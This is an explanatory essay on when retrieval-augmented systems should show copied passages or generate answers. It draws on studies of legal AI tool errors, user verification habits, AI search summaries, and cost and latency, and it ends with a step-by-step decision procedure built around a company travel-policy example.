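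A company could use the same method on a small scale. If the hotel table has sixty cities and two years, a simple program can turn it into 120 questions and answers without a language model. The company has to rebuild them whenever the policy changes, or the employee will receive last year's limit. The method covers only questions that someone anticipated. If the program doesn't write questions about trade fairs, an employee who asks about one will get the ordinary limit as the closest match.

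### Systems that return only copied text

Some current systems show only copied text, although a language model could easily write an answer. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes one that searches about 114,000 research papers on language technology. After an ordinary search, a small model with 150 million weights labels every token of the retrieved chunks as relevant or irrelevant. The program removes relevant stretches of fewer than 10 characters, joins neighbouring stretches at most 20 characters apart, and shows the user the result.

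The paper calls this "hallucination-free" question answering. Copying does prevent the system from inventing a statement, but the system can still copy the wrong one. Recski and colleagues tested it on 20 search queries with five retrieved chunks each, in which they had marked the relevant text themselves:

| | Selected words that were relevant | Relevant words that were selected |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 65.4% | 45.4% |
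| GLM-5 | 44.5% | 53.8% |
| Mistral Small, told to select more text | 34.2% | 73.0% |

The small model had the best balance of the two measures, but a third of the words it selected were irrelevant, and it missed more than half of the relevant ones. It was better at selecting nothing when a chunk contained nothing relevant. This was true of 53 of the 100 chunks, and the small model left 60 unmarked, while Mistral left only 35.

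These scores are rough, because the test is small and even specialists could disagree about which words are relevant. In one chunk of 4,700 characters, the researchers marked only one sentence of 92 characters as relevant. That chunk also shows how a search error carries over into copied text. The query asked for three conditions described in a 1991 paper, but the search returned chunks from four other papers on related subjects. Text copied from them would be genuine, but it probably wouldn't state the three conditions.

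### When a passage is enough, and when it isn't

Showing the retrieved text works best when one place in the documents contains the answer in a form the reader can use. The Oslo row meets this condition if the system also shows the table's headings.

The retrieved text alone is also the better choice when the exact wording matters. An employee who wants to dispute a rejected expense claim needs the clause itself, since a model may change "most" to "all" when it paraphrases. If she has to check the source anyway, a generated answer can save her some searching, but she still has to read the clause.

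Some people want every relevant document, not just an answer. An auditor looking for all the rules that mention a hotel limit needs a list she can work through. A model that receives eight chunks can describe at most those eight, and its answer may not show that others exist. For this task, the system should return a long list, preferably from both keyword and dense retrieval, and let the auditor decide where to stop.

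The question about a trade fair in Oslo is different because no passage contains the answer, 214.50 euros. An employee who sees both the table and the sentence below it can calculate the amount herself. But if the system highlights only the table row, she will probably stop at 195 and lose 19.50 euros a night. A generated answer can combine the two passages, show the calculation and give the result.

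Generation is also useful when the employee can't read the language the policy is written in, or when she wants a rule explained. In both cases the original text should stay on the screen, because she may need it if someone questions her claim.

Conversations also need a model, but sometimes only to write the search query. If the employee follows up with "And in Bergen?", a search for those words alone will find little of use. A model can rewrite her message as "What can I spend per night on a hotel in Bergen in 2026?", and the system can then show the Bergen row without generating an answer.

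### Legal research tools

Lawyers have to check their sources, so they gain less from a generated answer that may be wrong. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested research tools whose makers said RAG largely prevented invented answers. They wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered them before the test. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

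Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a summary of the institute's own study, reports that Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI gave such answers more than 17 per cent of the time, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research about a third of the time. All three made fewer errors than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, so retrieval helped, but less than advertised.

These products have changed since then. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article on a legal research website, advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions.

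A later comparison was more favourable to generated answers. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three specialised legal products and ChatGPT with a group of lawyers on 200 questions about American law. The AI products answered in July 2025, and the lawyers could use any research tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up half of each score, quality of the cited sources 40 per cent and presentation 10 per cent. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent, and the lawyers scored 69 per cent.

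The result doesn't show whether Westlaw and Lexis have improved. Vendors could withdraw their products before publication, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that all the market leaders are missing. Vals AI suspects that the lawyers lost points because their answers were shorter and left out parts of the reference answers.

The AI products scored about 80 per cent for accuracy when they gave an answer, so lawyers still have errors to find. Neither study measured how many they would find. Measuring that would require a test in which some lawyers check generated answers and others receive only search results.

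### What people do with a wrong answer

Experiments with the general public come closer to this. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. Some used a search engine, and 51 used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered from its weights, without retrieval. In the last of five tasks, this tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for one of the cars.

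| | Search engine | Generated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Correct choices, first four tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct choices, last task | 93% | 47% |

The difference on the first four tasks was not statistically significant. On the last task, all 24 people who received a right answer chose the correct car, and all 27 who received a wrong answer chose the wrong one. None of the 27 asked about the same car again. At the end, the two groups rated their tools similarly for reliability, but the group with generated answers rated its overall experience much higher.

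GPT-3.5 is an old model, and current systems with retrieval make fewer errors. But the experiment shows how people behave when an answer is wrong, and that may well be the same when errors are rarer. Readers who don't check the answers are as accurate as the tool, so on the last task the tool would have had to be right more than 93 per cent of the time to beat a search engine.

A less accurate generated answer is good enough when people search badly. *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making*, from the Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions, reports an experiment in which 1,503 people used either ChatGPT or Google to choose a smartphone or a theme park. On the theme park task, where the information was harder to find, 59 per cent of the ChatGPT users chose correctly, compared with 39 per cent of the Google users. The ChatGPT users were also faster, and only 12 per cent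 of them visited another website, compared with 73 per cent of the Google users.

Google's search page now shows generated summaries along with ordinary results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test of these summaries. In 4,326 searches, the share of correct summaries rose from 85 to 91 per cent after Google changed the underlying model, although the summaries became harder to verify. The test didn't measure how often people would have found the right answer in the ordinary results, so it can't show whether the summaries made them better informed.

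### Why a link to the source isn't enough

If people checked generated answers against their sources, many of these errors would do no harm. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether people check answers when they have an easy way to do it. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions along with a chatbot's answers, which were wrong half of the time. A button below the answer opened a Google search for the question, and a browser extension recorded the pages that people visited.

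Most people kept the same habit across all six questions, with 82 visiting ordinary web pages every time and 63 never doing so. How often people checked did not measurably depend on whether the chatbot was right. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, which helped them when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

The questions were all about facts that chatbots often get wrong, and the wrong options were common misleading search results. This may be why visiting ordinary web pages didn't predict whether people answered correctly. Consulting other AI tools did predict it, but people chose what to consult, so the tools may not have caused the difference.

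Citations can make matters worse. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) found that people trusted generated answers less than traditional search results on average, but that links and citations increased their trust even when the links and citations were wrong. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that users very rarely clicked on the sources cited in Google's summaries. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one.

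That study only observed people, and searches that produce a summary may need fewer clicks anyway. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ruled this out with an experiment in which a browser extension hid the summaries from 374 people for two weeks and left them in place for 396 others. When Google produced a summary, people who could see it clicked on outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 for those who couldn't. In a survey afterwards, both groups rated their search experience about the same.

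The summary's position seems to matter a great deal. Hiding a summary at the top of the page raised clicks from 0.32 to 0.60 per search, while hiding one lower down made no difference. Google decides where each summary goes, so the two groups of searches may also have involved different kinds of questions. Still, the result suggests that people are more likely to read a source if it comes before the generated answer.

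People may click less because they have already found the answer. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) mentions a search engine change that increased clicks but reduced the estimated share of people who were satisfied without clicking. A company should therefore measure whether its employees end up with the right hotel limit, not just how often they open the policy.

### What retrieved text leaves to the reader

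Readers given a list of results instead of a generated answer can still draw the wrong conclusion themselves. The 61 per cent of Google users who chose the wrong theme park did so without a generated answer. Yazan and colleagues also cite five experiments in which searching online made people 18 to 22 per cent more likely to believe false or misleading news articles.

In a fact-checking study that Yazan and colleagues describe, people checked claims faster with a chatbot's help than people who read Wikipedia passages, and were about as accurate overall. They did worse when the chatbot's explanation was wrong. A company therefore has to weigh the time its employees save on most questions against the mistakes they make when the generated answer is wrong.

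When the aim is to learn about a subject, the extra reading may be worthwhile. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* describes an experiment in which 1,979 people received the same results either as links to websites or as a summary. In that experiment and three others, people gained shallower knowledge from summaries than from web search. For a contested subject, separate results also make it easier to see who holds which view. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, found that generated summaries affected how 2,004 people thought about different issues. These advantages matter little when someone only needs to look up a fact such as a hotel limit.

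A copied passage can also be outdated or out of context, like last year's table or a sentence about trade fairs without the limit it refers to. The system should display the document's title, its period of validity, the section heading and any table notes. These details help the user notice a wrong passage, whereas a fluent generated sentence with a wrong amount gives few signs that the amount is wrong.

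### Cost and delay

Generation accounts for most of the wait in a typical RAG system. A search with the best embedding models took about 11 milliseconds in Singh's tests, while a complete RAG answer took 5.4 seconds in the comparison by Hamilton and colleagues. The two systems used different hardware and documents, but those differences alone can't explain so large a gap.

Extraction also takes time. The small model in ACL-Verbatim took 0.47 seconds per chunk on an ordinary processor, so five chunks processed one after another would take about 2.4 seconds. Highlighting a whole chunk requires no additional model.

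Cost matters less, at least inside a company. Hamilton and colleagues' RAG answers cost $0.0045 each. An employee who costs her company $30 an hour costs about $0.008 a second, so a generated answer pays for itself if it saves her one second overall. A public website with 10 million questions a month would pay $45,000 a month, which is a good reason to answer the easy ones without a model.

The employee's own time depends mainly on whether she checks the answer. Suppose she needs 15 seconds to read a passage and 8 seconds to wait for and read a generated answer. She is done in 8 seconds if she accepts the answer unchecked, but needs 23 if she also reads the passage to check it.

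Now suppose the system shows the passage first, and she asks for a generated answer only if the passage isn't enough. She then needs another 23 seconds to get that answer and check it. If p is the share of questions that the passage answers, her average time is:

```
15 + (1 − p) × 23  seconds
```

This is less than 23 seconds when p is above 65 per cent. For questions like the one about Oslo, showing the passage first is therefore faster than generating an answer and checking it. It is slower than accepting the answer unchecked, so skipping the check may account for much of the time that generation appears to save.

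### Deciding when to generate

A company can apply these findings to each question in the following order:

1. If the question asks for a total, an average or a count, query the database and show the conditions and the number of rows.
2. If the employee wants every document on a subject, return a long ranked list.
3. If a current stored answer matches the question, including its names and dates, return it with a link to its source.
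4. If one passage contains the complete answer, show that passage with its headings, notes and dates, and highlight the relevant part. Offer a generated explanation or translation on request.
5. If the answer needs several passages or a calculation, show the passages and generate an answer below them.
6. If the passages don't contain the answer, say so, and show the closest ones only as related reading.

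For the ordinary Oslo question, the system stops at the fourth step and shows the table, unless it has a stored answer. For the trade fair question, it continues to the fifth step and shows the table, the sentence below it, and then "195 × 1.10 = 214.50 euros per night". Ordinary code can do the multiplication once the model has identified the two numbers. For a hotel in Tromsø, the system reports that it found no limit, not that the company has none.

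The hardest part is deciding whether one passage is enough. A program can run the sufficiency check by Joren and colleagues on the best passage alone, then on several together. If only the larger set passes, the question belongs in the fifth step. The check will sometimes be wrong, but if the program shows the passage first, the employee can still ask for a generated answer.

A company with many past questions could train a model to choose between returning a passage and generating an answer. In *Fast or Better?*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) took this approach to a related decision, whether to search not at all, once or several times. They ran all three methods on each training question and labelled it with the one that needed the fewest searches to answer correctly. They trained one model on these labels and a second to favour reliability, even if that took more searches. A single setting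 from 0 to 1 controls how much weight each model gets.

Su and colleagues warn that a method that uses little compute may answer correctly by chance, and that this would teach the model to rely on it. When no retrieved document contained the answer, the 2020 RAG system still answered 11.8 per cent of questions correctly. Training data for a travel-policy system should count an answer as correct only if the system also showed the right evidence.

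When the system does generate an answer, it can highlight the parts most likely to be wrong. In a second experiment with 120 people, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured a number red if the model had given it a probability of 50 per cent or less. On the difficult task, the share of correct choices was 26 per cent without colours, 53 per cent with red alone and 58 per cent when more certain numbers were also coloured green. The warnings worked because many people asked again, and the researchers had made sure that the tool had the correct measurements for later queries. In a real system, a second query might return the same wrong number, so a red number should direct the employee to the table it came from.
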